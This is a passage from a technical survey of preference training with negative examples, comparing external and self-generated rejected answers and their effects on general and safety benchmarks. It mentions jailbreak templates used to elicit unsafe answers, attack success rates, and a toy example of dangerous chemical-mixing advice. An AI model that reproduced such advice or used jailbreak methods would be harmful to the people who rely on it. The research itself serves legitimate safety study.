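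Changing one answer in a pair also changes the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues ran a further test on UltraFeedback. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the chosen answers and widening the gap with worse rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

### Changing only the author of the rejected answer

Pan and colleagues also trained with the best external answers as chosen and fresh samples from the current model as rejected. They compared this with supervised training on the chosen answers, but their other experiments paired the same chosen answers with external rejected answers. Together, the results allow a rare comparison in which only the rejected answer changes. The scores for the UltraFeedback prompts are below.

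| Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| The model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| External, second best of five | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| External, worst of five | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The worst external answers did better than the model's own on four of the five tests, all except AlpacaEval. With the Open Assistant prompts, they again did better on four of five, this time all except GSM8K. So external negatives can teach more than the model's own, at least when the external ones are selected for being bad and the model's own are not selected at all.

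That selection is important because downward pushes on a model's random samples cancel out on average:

Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Suppose a model starts its answer with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time, and training lowers the probability of each word it samples. With a step size of 1, each sampled "No" lowers the logit of "No" by 0.1, and each sampled "Yes" raises it by 0.9. In ten typical samples, the nine decreases cancel the one increase. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with the model's own unselected samples as negatives is therefore approximately equivalent to supervised training on the chosen answers, plus a term that keeps the model close to the reference. The first two rows of the table are very similar, as this result predicts.

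A model can learn about bad answers from its own samples once a reward model or a person picks out the bad ones. Training updates from a fixed set of external answers don't generally cancel out, so they can change the model whether or not the answers are bad.

### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it can already write. They trained the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on pairs in which one small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer. No one checked which answer in a pair was better. The table shows average scores on 11 tests, including the small models' scores.

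| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | | 63.0 |

In the original data, GPT-4o had picked the chosen answers from the output of much stronger models, yet training on the best of the weak pairs worked just as well. The Qwen 1.5B answers improved Tülu by 2.1 points, even though Qwen 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu.

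Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs written entirely by models weaker than Llama 3. Supervised training on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

A simpler experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to add headings without teaching it when to stop. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average hardly changed.

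Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of external negatives. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers itself, and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. DPO raised the average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised training on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The model could already write the chosen answers, so the improvement probably came from the contrast with the external ones. However, the improvement was small, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with selected bad answers from the 8B model.

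To explain how two weak authors can help a stronger student, Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier. Let α_0, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student and the authors of the chosen and rejected labels agree with the truth, with 1 being perfect. Training moves the student towards the better author and away from the worse one. The useful part of this movement has size

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²)

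If the student has α_0 = 0.9 and the authors have 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038, which is positive even though both authors are much worse than the student. The authors' errors can still do harm if they align with the student's, but with many parameters the two sets of errors are usually almost unrelated. If training goes on too long, the student learns the authors' errors as well.

### Can both findings be right?

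The two claims are mostly compatible. Pan and colleagues' own results include an example of delta learning. When the second-worst external answer was chosen and the worst was rejected, Tülu's AlpacaEval score still rose from 12.7 to 25.8.

Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models and found that the chosen answers had to be roughly as good as the student's own for the best results. Beyond that point, better chosen answers added little to the average score. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers also helped only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs already had a larger gap than that, making the rejected answers even worse would do little, which is what they found. Their reward model used a different scale, so this can't be checked directly.

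The papers disagree mainly about whether improving the chosen answers still helps once they are good enough. Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores kept rising up to the best tier, while Geng and colleagues found that the average over 11 tests levelled off. The choice of test explains part of this difference, because the chosen answer's advantage in the first table was far larger on AlpacaEval than on the other tests.

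But weak pairs from Qwen 3B also did well on AlpacaEval, bringing Tülu to 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen 3B isn't really weak on that test, since it scores 17.8 and Tülu started at 12.2. When the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which scores only 7.2, Tülu reached 15.8. This pattern is closer to Pan and colleagues' account, though the Llama pairs fit it less well, because the model that wrote their chosen answers scores 18.7 and Tülu reached only 24.9.

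A developer would therefore want a rejected answer that is clearly worse than the chosen one, but widening the gap much further seems to bring little benefit. A clear gap isn't always enough to improve the model, either. Training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen's 72B model over those from its 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the training was suppressing rejected answers that were better than Tülu's own.

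### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Neither study measured how probable the rejected answers were under Tülu. Even if the answers had been extremely improbable, the tests would probably have missed most of what the training achieved. Pan and colleagues derive the ideal outcome of DPO when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

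Here π_w and π_l are an answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected answers. With β = 0.1, if an answer is twice as common among the rejected answers as among the chosen ones, its probability relative to an answer equally common in both falls by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024.

Now suppose this happens to two bad answers, one that the model gave 20% of the time and one that it gave once in a million. Removing the first changes a fifth of the model's output and could improve a test score a lot. Removing the second changes one answer in a million, and no test with a thousand questions would detect it. The training could have worked equally well on both. (Real training does not reach this ideal outcome, and it also affects answers that aren't in the data.)

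Low scores on general tests therefore don't show that external negatives are ineffective at preventing rare failures. These tests are better at detecting damage to ordinary answers, which matters whichever failures the developers want to prevent.

### Which tasks favour which source?

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the algorithm and the prompts the same and changed only the source of the answer pairs. For the external pairs, models from UltraFeedback's pool wrote both answers. For the model's own pairs, the starting model wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Switching the source therefore changed who wrote the chosen answer as well as who wrote the rejected one.

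Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher on AlpacaEval when trained on its own pairs for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), and when trained on external pairs for creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). The full test has 805 prompts, so each category's score is based on only a fraction of them. A plausible explanation is that a mathematics problem has a right answer, which the model can sometimes find by itself, while open-ended requests benefit from styles it wouldn't have tried.

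The two sources scored almost the same on average across all kinds of prompt, and an equal mixture scored higher than either. The table gives the AlpacaEval scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| External | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

Li and Khashabi describe the average improvement from mixing as 6.03 points, but that figure is for Tülu across two datasets. The corresponding figure for Llama is 3.0. Mixing also raised the average on eight other tests, for example from 62.1 with Llama's own pairs to 63.1.

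Variety alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Li and Khashabi made Llama's own answers more varied by sampling at higher temperatures, which picks unlikely tokens more often, and the score fell slightly from 26.9 to 26.2. When they asked the model for different answers, the score fell to 21.4. In both cases, the extra variety lowered the quality of the answers.

They also tried several ways of choosing which external pairs to keep. Selecting the pairs with the highest total quality usually worked better than selecting the ones to which Llama assigned the highest probability. This suggests that wording unlike Llama's own isn't the main problem with external pairs, but they measured probability by total log-probability, which favours short answers.

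Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% of their better UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included one of the model's own answers. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. They describe the added answers as rejected ones, but their procedure uses the best of eight samples as the chosen answer if it scores higher than the existing one, so some of the gain may come from improving the chosen answers.

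### Letting another model write the opening

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *InCo-DPO*, that neither source is always better. Pairs of answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better than the model's own pairs for a Mistral-7B model that had received little training after its initial fine-tuning. The models' own pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had received more. Wang and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to the higher quality of Qwen's answers. The comparison again changed the author of both the chosen and rejected answers, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit would come from the chosen ones.

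Their method combines the two sources within a single answer. Qwen writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model being trained continues from there. A reward model scores five such answers, and the best and worst become a pair. This works because a good opening tends to lead to a good answer. In Llama's answers, the score of the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the final score. Wang and colleagues report that pairs of mixed answers worked better than pairs made only from the model's own answers or only from external ones, and that Gemma won 60.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts.

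Developers could create negatives the same way. If they supplied "Yes," as the opening of the bleach answer, the model would write its own bad continuations of an opening it almost never produces. Wang and colleagues tried only openings from a stronger model, so we don't know how well this would work.

To measure how foreign an answer is, they use a weight from weighted preference optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024:

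w = exp( (1/n) · Σ_t log[ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, π(y_t) is the probability of the answer's token at position t, and Σ_v π(v)² is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position. A weight near 1 means the answer's tokens are about as probable as the model's own usually are. The weight is usually above 0.9 for the model's own answers and below 0.6 for external ones. WPO multiplies each pair's loss by the weights of its two answers, so pairs the model is unlikely to generate have less influence on training.

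Like the geometric mean in Gate-DPO, this average barely changes when a long answer starts with a single improbable word. WPO therefore mainly reduces the influence of answers that are improbable throughout.

### Why a fixed set of bad samples can ruin REINFORCE

Reusing bad answers is risky with plain REINFORCE because, unlike DPO, it has no coefficient that weakens the push against them. If correct answers have a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, training on a fixed dataset applies plain gradient descent to the log-probability of every wrong answer, with the same risk of collapse as in unlearning.

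When the model samples its own answers, the problem mostly corrects itself, because the model rarely samples an answer that has become unlikely. In a fixed dataset, a wrong answer keeps its full weight however unlikely the model has become to give it. Shifting all the rewards upwards can make training stable, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shift large enough to guarantee stability removes the negative examples altogether.

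Their method, TOPR, instead multiplies the push on each wrong answer by

min( π(y | x)/μ(y | x), 1 )

where μ is the probability under the model that produced the data. If the wrong answer has become ten times less likely than it was under μ, the push is a tenth as strong. Correct answers always keep a weight of 1, so the model can still learn a good answer that it rarely gives.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, about a third of them wrong, and then trained once on the whole set. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions were so malformed that they didn't state a final answer. PPO made little progress because most samples soon passed its limit on how far their probability could change. DPO improved steadily, but TOPR reached a clearly higher accuracy.

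The wrong solutions were useful. Training on the correct ones alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy, and TOPR did best when correct solutions made up only 10–20% of the total weight. In a longer experiment with several rounds of sampling, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for solutions drawn at random.

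The model itself wrote all of these solutions at the start of each round, so they were out of date but still its own. In a separate test, a 70B model wrote solutions to harder problems along with judgements of whether they were right, and an 8B model learned to judge from them. TOPR raised the 8B model's accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9%. Some of that gain came from better formatting, since unreadable judgements fell from 34.2% to 0.9%, and the figures don't separate the effect of bad examples from that of good ones.

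### What the taper leaves of the push

For an answer that the model would hardly ever write, the weight TOPR gives depends on μ. For example, the model gives the reply "Yes, it is safe." a probability of about 0.0000011. The table shows the weight TOPR would give this reply if another model had written it with a probability of 0.01.

| Choice of μ | Weight at the start | After the answer becomes ten times less likely |
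|---|---|---|
| The trained model's starting probability | 1 | 0.1 |
| The author's probability | 0.00011 | 0.000011 |
| 1, if the author is a person or a script | 0.0000011 | 0.00000011 |

When the weight uses the author's probability, the push is almost zero at the start of training, and it is even smaller for longer answers. If the author gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 10% higher than the model being trained does, the weight starts at about five billionths. The last row is practically the same as unlikelihood on the whole answer, which also barely pushes on improbable answers.

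If TOPR uses the model's own starting probability, the first push has full strength, as in NPO, and later pushes weaken about as fast as in NPO with β = 1. In the earlier single-token example, plain descent took 345 steps to make the token a thousand times less likely, and TOPR would take about 50,000.

The tiny weights are consistent with TOPR's objective, which is to increase the average reward of the answers the model actually gives. A failure that happens once in a million answers barely affects that average. But developers often add external negatives because such failures matter more to them than their effect on the average would suggest. They could restore the push by giving the failure a much larger penalty, for example −10,000 instead of −1. With the author's probability as μ, the bleach answer would then start with a push of about 1.1, and the push would still fade as the answer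 became rarer.

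## Does training against ready-made harmful answers make a model safer?

General tests rarely detect a failure that occurs once in a million answers. Safety tests use prompts that directly request harmful answers, so they should show more about what training against external negatives achieves. Researchers have trained models against supplied harmful text since at least 2019, and the models have often scored as safer on these tests. It is less clear whether the text needs to come from outside the model, or whether the model was unlikely to generate it before training.

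### Malicious replies and contradictions

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) wrote 500 malicious replies, such as "i will kill you", and trained small dialogue models not to give them. The models almost never gave these replies under greedy decoding, so He and Glass used an algorithm to search for prompts that made them more likely. In most tests, a reply counted as a hit if some prompt made each of its words at least as probable as an average word in an ordinary reply. They then used plain gradient descent to lower the reply's probability, mixed with ordinary training on good dialogue, until the reply no longer counted as a hit.

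The hit rate fell from 16.4% to 0% for a model trained on technical-support chats, from 27.8% to 3.8% for one trained on telephone conversations, and from 40.7% to 5.8% for one trained on film subtitles. It also fell for malicious replies outside the training list.

The replies were external negatives, but the training lowered their probability only when they followed prompts that made them fairly likely word by word. Such replies could still be very rare as a whole. In the technical-support model, an average word had a probability of about 1.7%, so a five-token reply that only just counted as a hit could have a total probability of about one in 750 million. Sampling would almost never have produced it, even with the right prompt.

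Plain descent also penalised harmless words. Many of the malicious replies contained "you" or "are", so the models began to give such words low probabilities in ordinary conversation. He and Glass therefore exempted the most frequent words from the penalty. In "i hate you", for example, they penalised only "hate".

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to about 110,000 contradictions, such as "I love running" after a speaker has said that they don't like running. These sentences also came from outside the model, but it already gave them fairly high probability. Their perplexity was 12.5 before training, compared with 36.7 for neutral replies, probably because a contradiction repeats many words from the sentence it contradicts. Training raised perplexity to 248.9 for contradictions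 and 39.4 for neutral replies, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The effect was much smaller when the contradictions followed a full conversation. Their perplexity rose from 35.9 to 63.5, a factor of 1.8 instead of 20. This may be partly because unlikelihood training pushes less on less probable tokens, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

One example from Li and colleagues suggests that the model learned more than a list of forbidden sentences. After training, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 if the speaker disliked running and 3.1 if the speaker liked it. Because the sentence was the same in both cases, its style could not explain the difference. However, they measured the probability of supplied sentences, not how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies.

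### Unwanted text in pretraining

Developers can also intervene during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate raw text, including its insults and leaked phone numbers. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and automatically scored every sentence or line of code. One version of the training used the ordinary loss for good segments and the unlikelihood loss for bad ones.

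Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxic text, and the resulting model was by far the hardest to provoke with adversarial prompts, but that model also became very bad at predicting the last word of a passage. Unlikelihood only slightly reduced personal information and badly formatted code, and for personal information it produced the model that was easiest to provoke. The results may differ partly because insults often contain words that are offensive in themselves, whereas a phone number consists of ordinary digits that the model needs elsewhere.

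Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trains on everything with the ordinary loss, so the model learns from the bad text without being trained directly against it. The model is later prompted with the "good" marker. The method reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved performance on language tasks.

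Later work also suggests that lowering the probability of harmful text may be unnecessary. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on data that included toxic Reddit posts. One version applied an unlikelihood loss to the most toxic sentences. Another left toxic sentences out of the loss but kept them in the context, so the model still had to use them to predict the harmless sentences that followed.

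Both versions recognised toxic text better than a model trained on it in the ordinary way, and both wrote less of it. But perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9 with unlikelihood and 17.1 without it, so unlikelihood seems to have also made some acceptable text less likely. The researchers had already limited it to the clearest cases because applying it more widely slightly damaged the model.

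Other developers remove or rewrite harmful text. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering made models safer but reduced their abilities more than any other method on two of their three tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports more encouraging results at a larger scale. Filtering suppressed unwanted capabilities in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the suppression withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful documents so that they explain the harm, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a benefit from starting such measures within the first fifth of pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining filtering with later safety training, in which the final model learns from a separate teacher model trained for safety, using outputs that the final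 model generated itself.

### Keeping the bad answers and discarding the good ones

Preference datasets pair each rejected answer with a chosen one, but the chosen answer may be harmful too. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi et al., 2024) examined PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which people judged the safety of model-written answers. Both answers were unsafe in 47% of the pairs and both were safe in 16%, so only 37% contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. When both answers are unsafe, DPO trains the model to prefer one harmful answer to another. GPT-4 preferred the answer labelled as chosen in only 47.6% of the pairs it judged.

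Duan and colleagues therefore discarded the chosen answers and kept only answers that people had labelled unsafe. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), contrasts each unsafe answer with several samples from the model itself. With the settings they used, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [(1/K) · Σ_i r(y_i) − r(y_l)])

r(y) = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Here y_l is the unsafe answer and y_1 to y_K are the model's samples. This is the DPO loss, except that an average over K samples replaces the single chosen answer. If one sample is harmful, the others dilute its effect.

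For each prompt, Duan and colleagues had the model generate 11 answers, each with a different instruction to avoid harmful content, and then removed the instructions for training. The samples therefore differ from what the model would ordinarily say. People supplied no good answers, but they told the model what a good answer should avoid.

The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

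| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Plain descent on unsafe answers, plus some ordinary training | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on 14,016 labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on 297,394 labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO with the model's instructed samples as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
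| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

D²O reduced harmfulness the most, even compared with DPO trained on more than 20 times as many labelled pairs. Helpfulness fell by 1.3 points, about as much as with DPO on labelled pairs. The harmfulness scorer was trained on the same dataset's safety labels, which might favour methods that also trained on those labels, but D²O also had the highest win rate when GPT-4 was the judge.

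The bad answers do seem to have contributed. Training on them alone, which turns the loss into NPO, still lowered harmfulness from 1.36 to −0.91, nearly as far as DPO did with the 14,016 labelled pairs. Supervised training on the instructed samples alone lowered it to −1.44 but also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 38.6 to 27.0. D²O used both the bad answers and the samples, and left the MMLU score unchanged.

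When Duan and colleagues sampled without the safety instructions, D²O reduced harmfulness only to 1.09, which was worse than using no samples at all. Many of the samples were presumably harmful, so the training made some bad answers more likely while making others less likely. A ready-made negative example may be of little use if the answer it is compared with is just as bad.

The unsafe answers may have been similar to what Alpaca would generate itself. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models derived from Alpaca wrote the answers in the dataset. Duan and colleagues also report generally good results for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2-1.5B, but the harmfulness scores don't measure how probable the unsafe answers were under any of the three models.

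### Changing who writes each answer

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared seven sources of safety pairs. They trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO with 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF. They tested each model on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

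The averages below are calculated from their results for the six models. "Labelled" answers come from the original dataset, where models wrote them and people chose between them.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled chosen | The model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| From a larger model | The model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
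| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Labelled chosen | Labelled rejected | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |

A reward model selected the best and worst answers in the three rows that mention them. In the first three rows, the model had written the rejected answer itself. Training on each model's own best and worst answers gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Repeating the experiment with prompts from Anthropic-HH gave a similar pattern. The source of the pairs barely affected scores on tests of general ability.

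The ranking depends partly on the measure. Wang and colleagues also used a keyword test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. By that test, training on pairs from eleven models worked better than training on the model's own pairs for five of the six models, and equally well for the sixth. But the keyword test is crude. One Mistral model had an attack success rate of 89% by keywords and only 3% by GPT-4o's ratings, presumably because many of its answers gave no harmful help but also contained no stock refusal phrase.

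GPT-4o's ratings can also be too strict. In one printed example, it gave the highest harmfulness rating to an answer that listed what a hacking script should do but contained no script. The results table has no row for the models before DPO, so it shows which pairs worked better but not whether the worst pairs made the models less safe.

### Learning to recognise the author

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise who had written an answer rather than what made it harmful. In the three worst conditions, the model being trained wrote all of the rejected answers and none of the chosen ones, so authorship always predicted the label.

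Suppose GPT-4o answers the bleach question with "No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, so please use only one at a time", and the small model answers "yeah just mix them". DPO widens the margin between the two answers through any difference between them, including politeness and punctuation. If the same differences recur in thousands of pairs, the model can reduce the loss by writing more like GPT-4o. It could then answer "Certainly! Combine them in equal parts", which has much of GPT-4o's style but is still dangerous advice.

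Small changes in style are enough to bring the loss close to zero. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01 once the margin has grown by 46, and the coefficient on the gradient is then a fiftieth of its initial size. For two answers of 200 tokens, this requires making each chosen token about 12% more likely and each rejected token about 11% less likely. If style alone produces those changes, the pairs barely train the model on anything else, including the difference between harmful and harmless advice.

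The loss did behave this way when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, falling almost to zero within the first few training steps. It fell slowly when the pairs were the model's own best and worst answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's best and worst answers overlapped. Across their experiments, attacks succeeded least often after training on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs very hard to separate also gave worse results, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

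The classifier may have told refusals from harmful answers by their content rather than their style, since the two say such different things. Even if it used style, the comparison can't isolate the effect of separability, because the conditions with the most separable pairs also used rejected answers that no one had selected for being bad.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove three cues from the pairs that combined labelled chosen answers with the model's own rejected ones. Before these changes, the attack success rate was 51%.

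| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Remove formatting artefacts, such as stray speaker labels | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose answers are equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes solved the problem. With 100 requests, chance typically moves such a rate by about five percentage points, so the first and last changes had no detectable effect. Other cues to authorship, such as vocabulary, could have remained after all three changes. But the changes would also have failed if the problem were the quality of the answers, so their failure only weakly supports the style explanation.

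### When only the rejected answer changes

The three worst conditions in *More is Less* used external chosen answers and the model's own rejected answers, so they are not evidence against using external rejected answers. Their poor results could come from the external chosen answers, the unselected rejected ones, or the mismatch between the two.

Two conditions in the table share the same source of chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. The average attack success rate was 56.5% when the rejected answers were the model's own and 25.7% when they were the dataset's external ones. In this comparison, training against external answers made every model safer than training against its own, lowering the attack success rate by 27 to 37 percentage points, far more than chance would explain.

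However, the two sets of rejected answers differed in more than who wrote them. People had judged the external ones worse than the chosen answers, but no one had checked the model's own. The models had already gone through supervised training on safety data, so some of their own answers may have been good refusals, which DPO would then have made less likely. The external rejected answers also came from the same sources as the chosen ones, so style was a less reliable cue to which answer was rejected.

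Another possible explanation is the safety of the chosen answers, rather than their style. By Duan and colleagues' count, almost half of the chosen answers in SafeRLHF are unsafe, because both answers in the pair are. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO against a model's own unselected samples is roughly equivalent to supervised training on the chosen answers. Training on unsafe chosen answers without a worse answer for comparison would teach the model to give harmful help. A labelled rejected answer can move the model in a safer direction even when both answers are unsafe. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's answers were presumably much safer than the dataset's but gave almost the same attack success rate.

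Other results confirm that changing only the chosen answers can make a large difference. Duan and colleagues ran DPO twice with the same unsafe answers. Replacing the labelled chosen answers with the model's own instructed samples improved the harmfulness score from −1.02 to −2.97, although that run also had 11 chosen answers per prompt instead of one. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the side effects of human-written refusals also came from the chosen answers, since the rejected answers were the model's own regardless of who wrote the refusals.

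The SORRY-Bench experiment is also an exception to the conclusion that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Training a model on its own pairs, most of which contained two refusals, made it refuse less often, while training it on pairs from other models did not. Both experiments suggest that whether the rejected answer is actually unsafe matters more than where it came from.

Recent training recipes use both ready-made answers and the model's own. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety pairs made from the model's own answers, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5. The best answer had to score at least 4, and the worst had to score at least one point lower than the best. A rejected answer could score 4 if the best scored 5, so rejected answers were not necessarily harmful. Such pairs also leave out failures that the model produces too rarely to show up in sampling.

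*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using five other open models to write the rejected answers. For harmful prompts, the developers obtained unsafe answers partly by using jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The same five models wrote the chosen answers. The developers filtered both sets for safety and picked one answer from each at random. Their stated purpose was diversity, but using the same models for both sets also makes it harder to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by which model wrote them. For harmless prompts, the rejected answers were needless refusals, so the model couldn't reduce the loss by refusing everything.

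## Does the push reach the behaviour or only the trained wording?

In the invented probabilities from earlier, the model answers the bleach question with "Yes, it is safe." about 1.1 times in a million. Suppose all the ways of giving the same dangerous advice add up to ten in a million. If training eliminated that one sentence, the risk would fall by only 11%, even if none of the lost probability went to "Sure, go ahead". To reduce the risk further, training would also have to make the wordings it didn't include less likely.

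The quantity that should fall is therefore a sum over B, the set of all answers that give the bad advice:

P(B | x) = Σ_{y in B} π(y | x)

Nobody can list every answer in B, so researchers check a few other ways of reaching the same content. They rephrase the answer, change the format of the question, switch to another language, or ask the model to spell out the answer or pick it from a list. They also need to check unrelated text, because if it becomes less likely by as much as the rephrasings do, training has made text less likely in general and hasn't singled out the behaviour.

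### Why training on one text changes another

One small step of plain descent on a text u moves the parameters against g_u, the gradient of its log-probability. If g_o is the gradient for another text o and η is the step size, the log-probability of o changes by approximately

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · ⟨g_o, g_u⟩

The same kind of overlap can make the chosen answer less likely in DPO, where it is a nuisance, but this method depends on it. If the two gradients are equally long and the angle between them is θ, then o falls by cos θ times as much as u. If they are perpendicular, o doesn't change, and if they point in opposing directions, o becomes more likely.

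Even a modest overlap can be useful because these changes are in log-probability. If training lowers the trained answer's log-probability by 10, that answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely. With a constant cosine of 0.3, a rephrasing's log-probability would fall by 3, making it about 20 times less likely. With a cosine of 0.1, it would become only 2.7 times less likely.

Ren and Sutherland split the effect into three factors. For one-token answers, the change in all the log-probabilities at another input is approximately

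Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the loss's push on the logits at the trained input. K measures how similarly the logits at the two inputs depend on the model's parameters. A converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Switching from DPO to NPO would change G but wouldn't by itself increase K between two wordings.

Their analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this directly on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For language models, calculating K would have taken too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on it.

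Two texts can overlap in K without being similar in meaning. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on different types of answer, texts written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another, whatever their content. They suggest that ChatGPT's favourite phrases act as a fingerprint. If one model writes all of a developer's negative examples, the push may therefore reach that model's style as well as the bad advice.

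The effect on other answers also depends on whether they share words with the trained one. Training against "Yes" directly changes the unembedding vector for "Yes", which can affect that word's probability wherever the hidden embedding is similar. An answer that starts with "Sure" doesn't use that vector, so the update can affect it through its meaning only by changing the earlier layers that both answers share.

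### Rephrasings fell, but so did everything else

During DPO, Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrasings that ChatGPT had written. One instruction asked for different words with the same meaning, and another asked for a different meaning in the same format. Because the rejected answers were external, this is one of the few measurements of how far a push against external negatives transfers beyond the trained wording.

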